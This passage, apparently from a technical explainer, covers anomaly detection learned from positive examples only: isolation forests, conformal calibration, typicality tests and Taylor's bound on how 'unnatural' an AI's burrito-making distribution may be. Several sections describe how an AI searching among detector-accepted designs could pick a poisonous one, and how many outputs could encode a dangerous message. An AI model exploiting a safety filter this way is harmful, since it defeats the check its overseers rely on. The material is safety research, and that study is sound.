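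The final score is usually high. In a symmetrical cloud of examples, a distant instance in any direction is equally likely to fall on the smaller or larger side of a cut, while an ordinary example is more likely to fall on the larger side. Slanted cuts therefore help most with an instance that is extreme in only one of many measurements, which the original forest barely distinguishes from ordinary ones. They also respond to measurements that never varied in training, because a slanted cut combines all the measurements. With a single measurement, though, a slanted cut is the same as an ordinary cut, so the four numbers still give an unbounded region.

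The extended forest is much less sensitive than the original to rotation of the axes, but its scores can change when the units do. An original isolation forest gives the same scores whether an engineer records burrito lengths in centimetres or millimetres, because it chooses measurements without regard to their scale and cuts each within its own range. In the extended forest, a measurement with a much larger range than the others dominates the sum $(x-p)\cdot v$ and determines nearly every cut.

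Hariri and colleagues suggest combining fewer measurements in each cut when the measurements' ranges differ widely. They think the original method would probably work best for examples that lie almost along one axis. Cortes describes another option, standardising the measurements at each node before combining them.

A designer can also make the forest more sensitive in certain directions. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) explains that if most cuts run nearly parallel to the horizontal axis, the forest responds more strongly to unusual vertical values. This would let a designer give more weight to a dangerous ingredient, provided someone already knows which one it is.

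### Central outliers and small clusters

Most earlier theory on anomaly detection was not specifically about isolation forests. Zheng and colleagues mention work on convergence and learnability, and a 2022 analysis of a modified forest that differs considerably from the original. Their own formula can be used to calculate which outliers the original method finds, at least when each data point is a single measurement.

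An isolation forest finds an outlier much more easily at the edge of the data than in the middle. With 1,000 ordinary numbers spaced one apart, a single outlier beyond one end has the shortest expected path as soon as its distance from the nearest ordinary number exceeds one. An outlier in the middle, with 500 ordinary numbers on each side, needs a gap of about 33 on both sides. Zheng and colleagues prove that this gap grows with the square root of the number of ordinary examples. A nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ would need a gap of just over one in either place.

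Uneven spacing also makes outliers at the edge harder to find. If the largest spacing between ordinary numbers is $U$ and the smallest is $L$, a gap of more than $U^2/L$ is enough to give the outlier the shortest path, under a mild condition on the spacing. For 100 numbers with spacings between 0.1 and 2, this threshold is 40. At smaller gaps, the forest fails on some arrangements. A nearest-neighbour detector that averages over five neighbours needs a gap of only 5.8, but the gap it needs depends on $k$, the number of neighbours. Zheng and colleagues consider it an advantage of the forest that it has no such setting to choose.

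These results concern outliers that were already among the training examples. The trees contain no cuts made to isolate a new instance in a gap, so its path length is a weighted average of those of its two neighbours. If the examples form two equal clusters of evenly spaced numbers, an instance between the clusters has a longer expected path than the outermost examples, no matter how wide the gap is. A threshold strict enough to exclude the gap would therefore also reject the examples at both ends, though these can be a small share of a large sample.

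Ting (2010), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*, argues that isolation forests rank instances by mass, the number of examples in a region regardless of its size or shape. A small, dense cluster of twenty examples can therefore look more anomalous than a thousand examples spread widely, while a density detector would rank them the other way round.

Ting tested this idea with Half-Space Trees, a related method that cuts each range in the middle. The data had 1,850 ordinary instances and a separate cluster of 150 anomalies, which became denser with each test. Ranking by mass stayed almost perfect, but ranking by nearest-neighbour density became worse than chance once the ordinary instances were more than three times as spread out as the anomalies.

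Ranking by mass is useful when the training data contain a burst of fraudulent payments. But if all the examples are genuine, a small cluster may be a rare, legitimate kind, such as the bean burritos that a kitchen makes once a month, and the detector would reject it. Zheng and colleagues' results show that this effect is limited, because the distance at which a forest detects a whole cluster at the edge grows with the square of the number of instances in the cluster.

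### More measurements and finite forests

The exact formula does not extend to several measurements, even in simple cases. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). The expected path length of the first point is 491/288, but calculating it for each measurement separately and averaging the results gives 492/288. Zheng and colleagues suspect that no general formula exists and suggest looking for upper and lower bounds.

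They also bound the error that comes from using a finite number of trees. For $M$ trees that each use $n$ examples, the probability that the average path length differs from its expected value by at least $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2 M}{n^2}\right).$$

This bound holds for any number of measurements. It treats the examples as fixed, so they don't have to be sampled independently. But it is very loose, and with 256 examples per tree, it requires about 121,000 trees to ensure an error below one cut with 95% probability. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the error fell rapidly as the number of trees grew from 100 to 1,000.

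Adding trees only makes the scores more stable. The bound compares a forest with the average of infinitely many forests built from the same data, and that average may itself accept an unbounded region. Neither the bound nor the path-length formula limits the share of future positive instances that the detector rejects, so any such guarantee has to come from how the designer sets the threshold.

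## Thresholds calibrated on positive examples

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold so that the rate of false rejection has a known limit. It works with any novelty score, including an isolation forest's, and has four steps:

1. Divide the positive examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
2. Fit the novelty score $s$ using only the training set.
3. For a new instance $x$, count the calibration examples $X_i$ that score at least as high, and compute the p-value

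$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

4. Reject $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the chosen rate of false rejection.

With 99 calibration examples and a rate of 5%, the detector rejects an instance when four or fewer of those examples score at least as high.

### Why the rate holds for any score

The proof relies on exchangeability. Random instances are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent.

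Suppose that the new instance is genuine and exchangeable with the calibration examples. The score was fixed before any of these $n+1$ instances came into play, so their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new instance is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Its p-value is its rank from the top divided by $n+1$. The detector therefore rejects it only if it is among the top $k$, where $k$ is $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down, and the probability of this is

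$$\frac{k}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

Ties can only increase the p-value, so the limit still holds.

The guarantee holds regardless of the number of measurements or the quality of the score. A random score would satisfy it by rejecting about 5% of all instances, including poisoned burritos. A score that memorises the training set, giving 0 to its members and 1 to everything else, usually gives every calibration example a 1. The threshold is then 1, and the detector accepts every possible instance.

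### Four examples are too few

With $n$ calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. If the calibration set is 3, 5, 13 and 19, this is 1/5, so a detector that rejects at the 5% level can never reject anything, not even $9^{999}$. Rejecting anything at 5% requires at least 19 calibration examples, and with exactly 19 the new instance has to score higher than all of them.

At a rate of 20%, four examples are just enough. If the designer guessed beforehand that the concept is centred on 10 and used distance from 10 as the score, the detector accepts numbers from 1 to 19. But calibration uses all four examples, leaving none for training.

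Full conformal prediction avoids dividing the examples by adding the new instance to them, fitting the score to all $n+1$, and ranking the new instance among them. The proof still holds if the fitting method ignores the order of the instances, but the detector has to refit the score for every instance it tests. Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2013), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets*, do this with a kernel density estimate. For the four numbers at a rate of 20%, a kernel of width 5 then gives the region from −4.4 to 21.8. A kernel of width 1 overfits, and when the threshold was the examples' lowest density, its region covered little beyond the examples themselves. With calibration, the same overfitting produces a loose region, from −3 to 25.

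### An average rate and the rate in hand

The proof averages over calibration sets as well as new instances, but a designer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one can give a much higher rate of false rejection. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a known result to describe how this rate varies between calibration sets. If the score has a continuous distribution and the examples are independent, the true false rejection rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$.

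With 19 calibration examples and a chosen rate of 5%, the true rate is above 5% with probability 38% and above 10% with probability 14%. With 99 examples, the probability that the true rate is above 10% falls to 2.5%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 5% needs 59 examples, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. The detector may then reject only instances that score higher than all 59.

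This calculation covers one rate fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that, with a chosen probability $1-q$ over the draw of the calibration set, are valid for every rate at once. The designer can therefore choose the rate after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration examples and $q = 0.1$, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. In the simplest version, the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration examples is $1 - q^{2/n}$, so at $q = 0.1$ a detector needs at least 90 examples to reject anything at 5%.

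Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and adjusted p-values using isolation forests on seven data sets. A tenth of the instances in each test set were outliers. They aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of genuine instances among those rejected, at 20%. The ordinary p-values achieved this on average, or very nearly. But across random splits into training and calibration data, the 90th percentile of the rate was between 23% and 30% on six of the seven data sets. With the adjusted p-values, it was never above 20.2%, but fewer outliers were caught.

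| Data set | Outliers caught, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught, adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Cover | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% |

On the last two data sets, the calibrated forests accepted nearly all of the outliers.

### Adding a small volume

Lei and colleagues prove that their region contains the chosen share of future instances for any distribution and any kernel width, but guaranteeing a tight region requires assumptions about the density. If the density is smooth, and neither too flat nor too steep where it crosses the threshold, the region approaches the minimum volume set. In the usual cases it converges as fast as Rigollet and Vert's method, which requires the density threshold in advance. Lei and colleagues warn that the region can be far from the smallest possible in high dimensions.

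The learner can also choose the kernel width without negative examples. It uses half of the positive examples to find the width that gives the smallest region, then builds the final region from the other half. Because the second half played no part in choosing the width, the limit on false rejections still holds.

Without assumptions about the density, no method can guarantee a small region. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove this for the number line in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*. If a method's region contains 90% of future instances on average for every distribution, then for some distribution its expected volume is at least that of the smallest region containing 99.9%.

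To see why, suppose that all positive instances lie in a million tiny specks scattered at random between 0 and 1, with a total length of 0.001. A sample of 100 will almost never include two instances from the same speck, so it looks like a sample from the whole interval. The method must also work when instances do come from the whole interval, so it has to return a region about 0.9 long. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing their algorithm only with unions of a fixed number of intervals. The algorithm comes close to the smallest such union for any distribution.

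### Why positive examples cannot bound false acceptance

Shrinking the accepted region does not limit the false acceptance rate unless the region becomes empty. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of positive instances, $P_1$ the distribution of negative ones, and $A$ the accepted region, so that the false acceptance rate is $P_1(A)$. The learner computed $A$ from draws of $P_0$ alone, and those draws do not constrain $P_1$. If $A$ contains even one instance, $P_1$ could put all its probability there, and the rate would be 100%.

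The negative instances need not be so contrived. If the measurements leave out whatever makes a burrito poisonous, $P_1$ may be the same as $P_0$. In that case, a detector that rejects at most 5% of the good burritos accepts at least 95% of the poisoned ones.

The smallest box avoided false acceptances only because the concept was known to be a box. Density methods rely instead on negative instances being spread uniformly. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that such a detector can do arbitrarily badly if negative instances are concentrated where positive ones are common.

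### What an unlabelled sample adds

Suppose the learner also has a sample of unlabelled instances, of which an unknown share $\pi$ are negative. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is enough to learn where the negative instances lie. If $r$ is the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate, the detector accepts the following share of the unlabelled stream:

$$(1-\pi)(1-r) + \pi a.$$

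When $r$ is fixed and $\pi$ is above zero, this share is smallest exactly when $a$ is smallest. So, without knowing $\pi$, the learner can look for the region that accepts the fewest unlabelled instances while accepting, say, 95% of the positive examples.

For example, suppose contaminated burritos make up 10% of deliveries and all weigh between 300 and 305 grams, as do 4% of the good ones. If this is a common weight for good burritos, a density method will accept every contaminated one. But 13.6% of the unlabelled burritos fall in this band, compared with 4% of the positive examples. Rejecting this band removes all of the contaminated burritos and only 4% of the good ones.

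Blanchard and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for $n$ positive examples and $m$ unlabelled instances. With probability at least $1-q$, the false acceptance rate exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$\frac{c}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{\frac{V\ln n + \ln(1/q)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{V\ln m + \ln(1/q)}{m}}\right),$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class of detectors and $c$ is a constant. The false rejection rate may also exceed its limit by an amount that vanishes as the samples grow. (*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) contrasts this with conformal p-values, which control the false discovery rate with no error term.) The theorem has several conditions:

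- The unlabelled sample comes from a stream that contains some negative instances, so $\pi$ is above zero.
- Each sample consists of independent draws, and the two samples are independent of each other.
- The class of detectors has finite VC dimension, and some best detector in it has exactly the permitted rate of false rejection.

Rare dangers take many more examples to learn because the bound contains the factor $1/\pi$. If one burrito in a thousand is contaminated instead of one in ten, the bound is 100 times larger, and it takes about 10,000 times as many examples to compensate.

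If the unlabelled sample contains no negative instances, the learner must separate two identical distributions, and the region can be arbitrarily poor. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, suggest mixing a small share of uniform artificial points into the unlabelled sample. When there are no real negative instances, these points lead the learner to a density level set. When there are real negative instances, they outweigh the artificial points, provided that the artificial share shrinks as the sample grows. If that share shrinks too fast, the artificial points will have too little influence when there are no real negative instances.

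The learned region is the best one for the kinds of negative examples that appeared in the stream. If ricin never appeared in the deliveries, the unlabelled sample provides no evidence for excluding it.

### Drawn and selected instances

All of these rates apply to examples drawn at random. If an AI instead searches many burrito designs that the detector accepts and makes the cheapest one, neither kind of error occurs at its usual rate.

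Suppose an unlabelled sample has somehow established that only one random design in a million is both accepted and poisonous. If the poisonous designs are also the cheapest, an AI that searches ten million independent designs for the cheapest accepted one will choose a poisonous one with probability above 99.99%. In general, if a random design is falsely accepted with probability $a$, a search through $N$ designs picks a bad one with probability at most $Na$, however the AI chooses among them. This bound is useful only when $N$ is much smaller than $1/a$, and positive examples alone are not enough to estimate $a$.

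The four numbers show the same effect on a small scale. The full conformal region with a kernel of width 5 ran from −4.4 to 21.8, so a program that looks for the smallest integer in it will return −4, seven below the smallest example.

Selection also changes the false rejection rate. If the AI draws 20 good burritos and selects the one with the highest novelty score, a detector whose actual false rejection rate is 5% will reject the selected one 64% of the time.

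### Calibration when the sampling changes

Researchers have recently tried to restore the guarantee when calibration and test instances come from different distributions. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of a detector for adversarial prompts to a language model. If the harmless examples come from a chosen group of people, they may differ from ordinary users' harmless prompts, and the detector may reject too many of those prompts.

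The usual correction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced for conformal prediction in 2019, gives each instance a weight $w(x)$, the number of times more likely it is in use than in calibration. The p-value becomes

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s(X_i)\ge s(x)} w(X_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(X_i)}.$$

Suppose one burrito in 30 contains beans where the calibration examples were made, and one in three does where the detector will be used. A bean burrito then has weight 10 and any other burrito about 0.69. Suppose also that none of the 19 calibration burritos contains beans, and that a new bean burrito scores higher than all of them. Its ordinary p-value is 0.05, so the uncorrected detector rejects it, but its weighted p-value is 0.43, so the corrected detector accepts it.

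The same arithmetic makes it hard to reject anything with a large weight. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) studies weighted calibration when examples are few. It also notes that weighted p-values lack a form of positive dependence that the standard method of controlling the false discovery rate requires, so Jin and Candès developed a different procedure.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) reports a simulated shift in which weighting restored control of the false discovery rate. It also says the correction works only if every kind of instance that can occur in use could also have occurred in calibration. This condition fails if a burrito of a kind that no kitchen makes appears in use. As an instance becomes less likely in calibration relative to use, its weight grows without limit and its p-value approaches one, so the detector accepts it. This keeps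 false rejections rare, but a conservative concept should reject such instances.

Weights don't help when the examples come in groups. *PathoSafe*, a study of pathogen detection, calibrated on individual cells from microscope slides, although cells on the same slide tend to be alike. The certificate held on only 20% of new splits of the data. The study also calibrated on whole slides, which gave a looser certificate. Similarly, 200 burritos from ten batches may provide little more information than ten independent examples, and ten are too few to reject anything at the 5% level.

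*ConfHit* (2026) comes closest to the problem of selected instances. It applies weighted p-values to candidates from generative design, where a model proposes new objects. Computing the weights requires knowing how likely each candidate is under the generator compared with the calibration data. Searching further among the candidates changes the weights.

For a simple search, one can calculate the change. Suppose an AI draws $N$ good burritos and keeps the cheapest. If a share $F$ of all good burritos are cheaper than a given one, its weight is

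$$w = N(1-F)^{N-1},$$

which is close to $N$ for the very cheapest. The weights of the calibration examples average about one, so rejecting such a burrito at 5% can take about $19N$ calibration examples, or 19,000 for a search through 1,000 burritos. That many examples would control how often the detector rejects a good burrito after the search, but would still give no limit on how often it accepts a poisoned one.

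## High-density regions and typical sets

Most of the detectors described so far accept an instance if the density of positive examples is high around it. In high-dimensional spaces, the point of highest density can be far from every example, and a program that searches for the most normal instance will move towards that point. An alternative is to accept only instances whose log-density is close to the average log-density of a random draw from the distribution. Information theorists call these instances the typical set.

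### A ball and a shell

Suppose each instance has 100 independent measurements, and each measurement follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The density is highest at the centre, where every measurement is zero. At distance $r$ it is lower by a factor of $e^{r^2/2}$, which at $r = 10$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. But there is far more volume further out. A thin layer at distance $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{99}$, so the probability that a draw lands in it is proportional to

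$$r^{99}\,e^{-r^2/2}.$$

The density of the distance $r$ from the centre is largest at $r = \sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. Random draws lie about 10 from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and only about one in $10^{15}$ comes within 5.

The density depends only on distance, so the minimum volume set for any share of the draws is a ball around the centre. To find the typical set, let $H$ be the entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over random draws. An instance is typical if $-\ln p(x)$ is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $H$. For $d$ standard Gaussian measurements, this condition simplifies to

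$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,\lVert x\rVert^2 - d\,\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

which describes a shell of radius about $\sqrt d$.

| Region | Distance from the centre | Share of draws | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum volume ball | 0 to 11.15 | 95% | $1.3 \times 10^{65}$ |
| Typical shell | 8.51 to 11.30 | 95% | $4.6 \times 10^{65}$ |

The shell excludes the 1.7% of draws closest to the centre, so it must include an equal share further out, where the same probability takes up much more volume. The excluded central region has only about two trillionths of the volume of the 95% ball.

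### Why volume does not decide between them

The shell has 3.6 times the volume of the ball, but in 100 dimensions this is a small difference, because increasing the ball's radius by 1.3% would increase its volume by the same factor. A general result in Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory* explains why the two volumes have to be close in this sense.

Suppose the $d$ measurements are independent and identically distributed, and let $H_1$ be the entropy of one of them. In the typical set, the density lies between $e^{-d(H_1+\varepsilon)}$ and $e^{-d(H_1-\varepsilon)}$. Its total probability is at most one, so its volume is at most $e^{d(H_1+\varepsilon)}$. Now take any other region that holds 95% of the probability. For large $d$ the typical set holds nearly everything, so at least 94% of the probability lies in both regions. The density there is at most $e^{-d(H_1-\varepsilon)}$,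 so the other region has a volume of at least

$$0.94\,e^{d(H_1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The two volumes are therefore equal to first order in the exponent, meaning their logarithms, divided by $d$, approach the same number. In the example, the logarithms are 149.9 and 151.2.

A designer who wants the smallest region will still choose the ball, but the centre adds so little volume that its size is almost no reason to include or exclude it.

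### Is the densest instance normal?

The argument for using the ball is that no smaller region contains as much probability. Its centre may also be a good instance of the concept. Taylor and colleagues wanted their system to make a fairly average screwdriver, and one with average length, weight and thickness seems to be what they meant.

However, whether an average instance is ordinary depends on the measurements. If they are pixel brightnesses, the average may be a uniformly grey image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues show in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that random draws from a Gaussian centred on such an image never resemble it.

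Taylor made a similar point about burritos in a comment on *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. A reader had suggested choosing burritos with low information content, which means high probability. Taylor replied that under almost any distribution these would be "small, cold, crystalline ones". In the earlier example, there were $10^{30}$ ordinary arrangements of atoms and $10^{20}$ crystalline ones. If the learner gives the crystalline ones a total probability of only one in a million, each has a probability of $10^{-26}$, which is 10,000 times that of an ordinary one.

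Image models show the same effect. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for high-density images in diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The search found blurry images and unnatural cartoons with higher densities than regular samples, although the training data contained no cartoons.

This is a problem with using density mainly when a program searches for the densest instance. A detector that only sorts random draws will almost never be given one near the centre, so the choice between ball and shell hardly affects its results.

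### Testing for typicality

Glow, a neural network that computes the density of an image, was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to its training images, yet it never generated a house number. To explain this kind of failure in image models, Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that the house numbers were like points near the centre of a Gaussian, which have high density but lie outside the typical set.

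Their test works on a batch of $M$ instances:

1. Average $-\ln p(x)$ over the training examples to estimate the entropy.
2. Average $-\ln p(x)$ over the batch, and take the absolute difference from that estimate.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from held-back examples and compute the same difference for each.
4. Reject the new batch if its difference exceeds the 99th percentile of these.

The test rejected every batch of ten house numbers, but only 42% of batches of two. With a similar model of clothing images, it rejected every batch of ten handwritten digits and 14% of batches of two. In both cases it rejected 1% or 2% of genuine batches.

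Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, but a program that has to judge a single burrito has no batch to average. In the Gaussian example, suppose outliers have 10% more variance in every measurement. Their squared distance from the centre averages 110 instead of 100, but the standard deviation for a single ordinary draw is 14, so one outlier is typically only 0.7 standard deviations above the ordinary average. Averaging 25 draws divides the standard deviation by five, which puts a batch of 25 outliers about 3.5 standard deviations above it.

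Some failures persisted in large batches. A model of celebrity faces assigned CIFAR-10 photographs an average log-density closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold on this difference could reject the photographs and accept the faces.

The test also makes little sense when each example has few measurements. A Gaussian fitted to 3, 5, 13 and 19 has mean 10 and variance 41. If the threshold is just loose enough to accept all four examples, the test accepts 1 to 9 and 11 to 19 but rejects 10. In one dimension, draws fall most often around the mean, so there is no reason to reject values there.

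### One number cannot describe an instance

In the Gaussian example, an instance with the value 10 in one measurement and zero in the other 99 lies inside the ball and exactly in the middle of the typical shell, because both regions are defined only by distance from the centre. Yet one of its measurements is ten standard deviations from the mean, the kind of extreme value in a neglected variable that Russell warned about.

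Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give another example, in which two numbers repeat throughout the sequence of measurements and their squares always sum to two. The average square is then exactly one, so the test misses the repetition. Wang and colleagues said that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single instances from general distributions. They proposed checking a sequence of residuals, the parts of each pixel value that the earlier ones do not predict, for correlation. If $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between residuals $l$ places apart, the statistic is

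$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

and a high value suggests an outlier. This catches the repeating pair.

They also fitted a plain Gaussian to CIFAR-10 images. It assigned images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images 98% of the time, so the failure was not peculiar to neural networks.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that a test based on one statistic of a single instance does no better than chance against some kinds of outlier, even if the tester knows the true distribution. For example, flipping signs in standard Gaussian draws so that the first two measurements always have the same sign does not change the draws' distances from the centre, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can detect the difference.

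Zhang and colleagues also argue that preferring the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose an instance is a row of 100 coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads. The typical set contains rows with about 75 heads and excludes the most probable row, which is 100 heads. Replacing one row of 75 heads with the row of 100 heads keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, because the new row is about 850 billion times as probable as the old one. Unlike other small sets of high probability, the typical set has members that are nearly equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need this property.

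They attribute the house-number result to errors in the models. Nobody would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 photographs, however many were collected, so its true density there should be zero. A small error can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million genuine images, all equally probable, and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that moves 1% of the probability to the impossible images makes each of them slightly more probable than a genuine one. The average log-probability of genuine images falls by only 0.01, so the model still scores very well on that measure. On this view, the typicality test helps because it compensates for a known error in the model.

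Zhang and colleagues' explanation weakens the evidence from house-number images, but it doesn't make the centre of a Gaussian any less strange, because the density there is exactly right.

### What later work found

One reply to these criticisms is to use several statistics computed by the model. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) does this with a method called DoSE, which checks whether each statistic is unusual compared with its values on ordinary data.

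In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested both methods on a newer kind of model that converts random noise into images and can also run in reverse. Their own method converts an image back into noise and checks whether the resulting numbers look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the probability that a random outlier scores as stranger than a random CIFAR-10 image.

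| Outliers | Low density | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |

Typicality corrected most of the failure on house numbers, but on faces it was worse than chance. The images it ranked as strangest were genuine CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, which have unusually high densities. The noise test would reject both the centre of the Gaussian and the instance with a single value of 10, because a row of zeros does not look like Gaussian draws. But it also flags some genuine images with plain backgrounds, because the model fails to turn them into proper noise.

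*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) notes that the typicality test detects only changes that shift the average log-density and that it is weaker on small batches. *SCOPED* (2025) nevertheless applies the idea to single instances in diffusion models, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares typicality with other methods on EEG recordings.

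*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) analyses how the failure of density depends on dimension. If the outliers' measurements vary sufficiently less than the ordinary ones, the outliers' average log-density exceeds the ordinary average by an amount that grows in proportion to $d$, the number of measurements. For example, suppose ordinary measurements are standard Gaussian and outliers have the same mean but half the standard deviation. Each measurement then adds 0.375 to the difference. With 100 measurements the difference is 37.5, more than five times the standard deviation of the log-density among ordinary draws. With ten, it is only 1.7 times that standard deviation. This may help explain why the failure is common with images, which have thousands of pixel values, and rare with tabular data.

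Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, agree that typicality is more relevant than density, but think that the choice between notions of typicality can be arbitrary. They also show that a more accurate density model may be worse at detecting outliers. Suppose ordinary instances follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2. The correct model of the ordinary instances is centred at 0, so it assigns −2 and 2 the same density. Moving its centre far to the left makes the model much less accurate but improves detection, because density then decreases from left to right across the instances. A one-class learner, however, could not know that the outliers lie on the right.

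### Limiting the distribution of outputs

Taylor's 2015 post takes a different approach, which avoids having to decide whether the centre is normal. It limits how a program chooses its outputs instead of judging each output separately. Let $b$ be the natural distribution of burritos, learned from the training examples, and let $f$ be the distribution from which the program draws the burritos it makes. The bits of unnaturalness of $f$ are

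$$k = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

Suppose the program's factory can make only the burritos in a feasible set $F$, and the program samples from $b$ restricted to that set. Every feasible burrito becomes $1/P_b(F)$ times as probable, where $P_b(F)$ is the probability that a natural burrito is feasible. The unnaturalness is therefore $-\log_2 P_b(F)$. If one natural burrito in eight is feasible, this is 3 bits. If the factory can make only dangerous burritos, the program is guaranteed to produce a dangerous one. The unnaturalness is then a warning, because it is high when the feasible burritos are extremely rare among natural burritos.

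A low value limits the expected harm. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of making burrito $x$, which may be any number that is not negative. Since $f(x) \le 2^k b(x)$ for every $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_f[c] = \sum_x f(x)\,c(x) \le 2^k \sum_x b(x)\,c(x) = 2^k\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

If one natural burrito in a million is poisonous, a program with 3 bits of unnaturalness makes a poisonous one at most eight times in a million. This bound doesn't require a list of poisons or any negative examples. It also covers selection, because a program that draws $N$ burritos from $b$ and keeps one by any rule has at most $\log_2 N$ bits of unnaturalness.

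In the Gaussian example, restricting $b$ to either the 95% ball or the 95% shell gives an unnaturalness of 0.07 bits. If the program instead makes only instances within 5 of the centre, the unnaturalness is about 50 bits and the bound is useless, even though the centre itself is allowed.

The definition uses the maximum ratio, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over draws from $f$. One reader thought the maximum harder to exploit. Suppose a program samples from $b$ 99.9% of the time and otherwise makes a poison whose natural probability is $2^{-1000}$. The divergence is about 1 bit, but the unnaturalness is 990 bits.

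The guarantee depends on $b$, which Taylor assumed would be learned with unlimited computing power. Real density estimates are poor in high dimensions. If the learned $b$ makes poison a thousand times too common, the real bound is a thousand times weaker. Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) considers examples made while cosmic rays had raised carbon-14 levels in all food. A system might then add tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon, so that its burritos match the examples. Taylor objected that the machines would be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but noted that $b$ allows for some burritos with metal in them.

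### Paralysis, repetition and butterfly effects

Taylor lists several problems with the proposal, including paralysis. Any new way of making burritos produces some that older methods would almost never produce, so a strict limit may force the system to make near-copies of natural burritos. Most of these deviations are harmless, but the measure does not distinguish them from dangerous ones, and Taylor had no clear solution.

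More varied examples can make the problem worse. If $b$ is uniform over the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19, a program that always outputs 7 has 3.2 bits of unnaturalness. If more varied examples make $b$ uniform over all 50 odd numbers below 100, the same program has 5.6 bits, even though the user meant to allow more outputs. Taylor suggested raising the limit as the user adds examples.

Repeated sampling is a bigger problem. If a program draws 100 burritos independently from a distribution with 3 bits of unnaturalness, the whole sequence has 300 bits. The bound still works for harms that add up, such as the number of people poisoned, but not for harms that depend on the combination of burritos. Taylor worried that many burritos could together reveal most of $f$, and that $f$ could contain a dangerous message. A possible remedy is to define a natural distribution over burrito distributions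 and limit how unnatural the process that chooses $f$ may be.

The last problem is that even an ordinary burrito may change the course of history, so its expected cost could be enormous. An equally large expected benefit would normally balance this, but the bound covers only the cost. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half of all burritos with good long-term effects and leave the half with bad ones. Taylor thought it might help to limit how well a bounded computation can exploit such effects. A reader proposed comparing the probable futures with and without each burrito. If the futures differ greatly for only a few burritos, those are the ones to worry about, but if they differ for many, the system can predict butterfly effects.

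## Features, metrics and reference measures

Most of the methods so far depend on volume, density or distance, which depend on the scale chosen for each measurement. On the ordinary number line, the shortest interval that holds three of the four examples runs from 3 to 13 and leaves out 19. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios, that interval has length $\ln(13/3) \approx 1.47$, while the one from 5 to 19 has length $\ln(19/5) \approx 1.34$, so the shortest interval leaves out 3 instead.

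Isolation forests show the same switch, even though they do not use distances. The shortest expected path belongs to 19 on the ordinary scale but to 3 on a logarithmic scale, where 3 takes 1.86 cuts and 19 takes 1.99.

### How density changes with the coordinates

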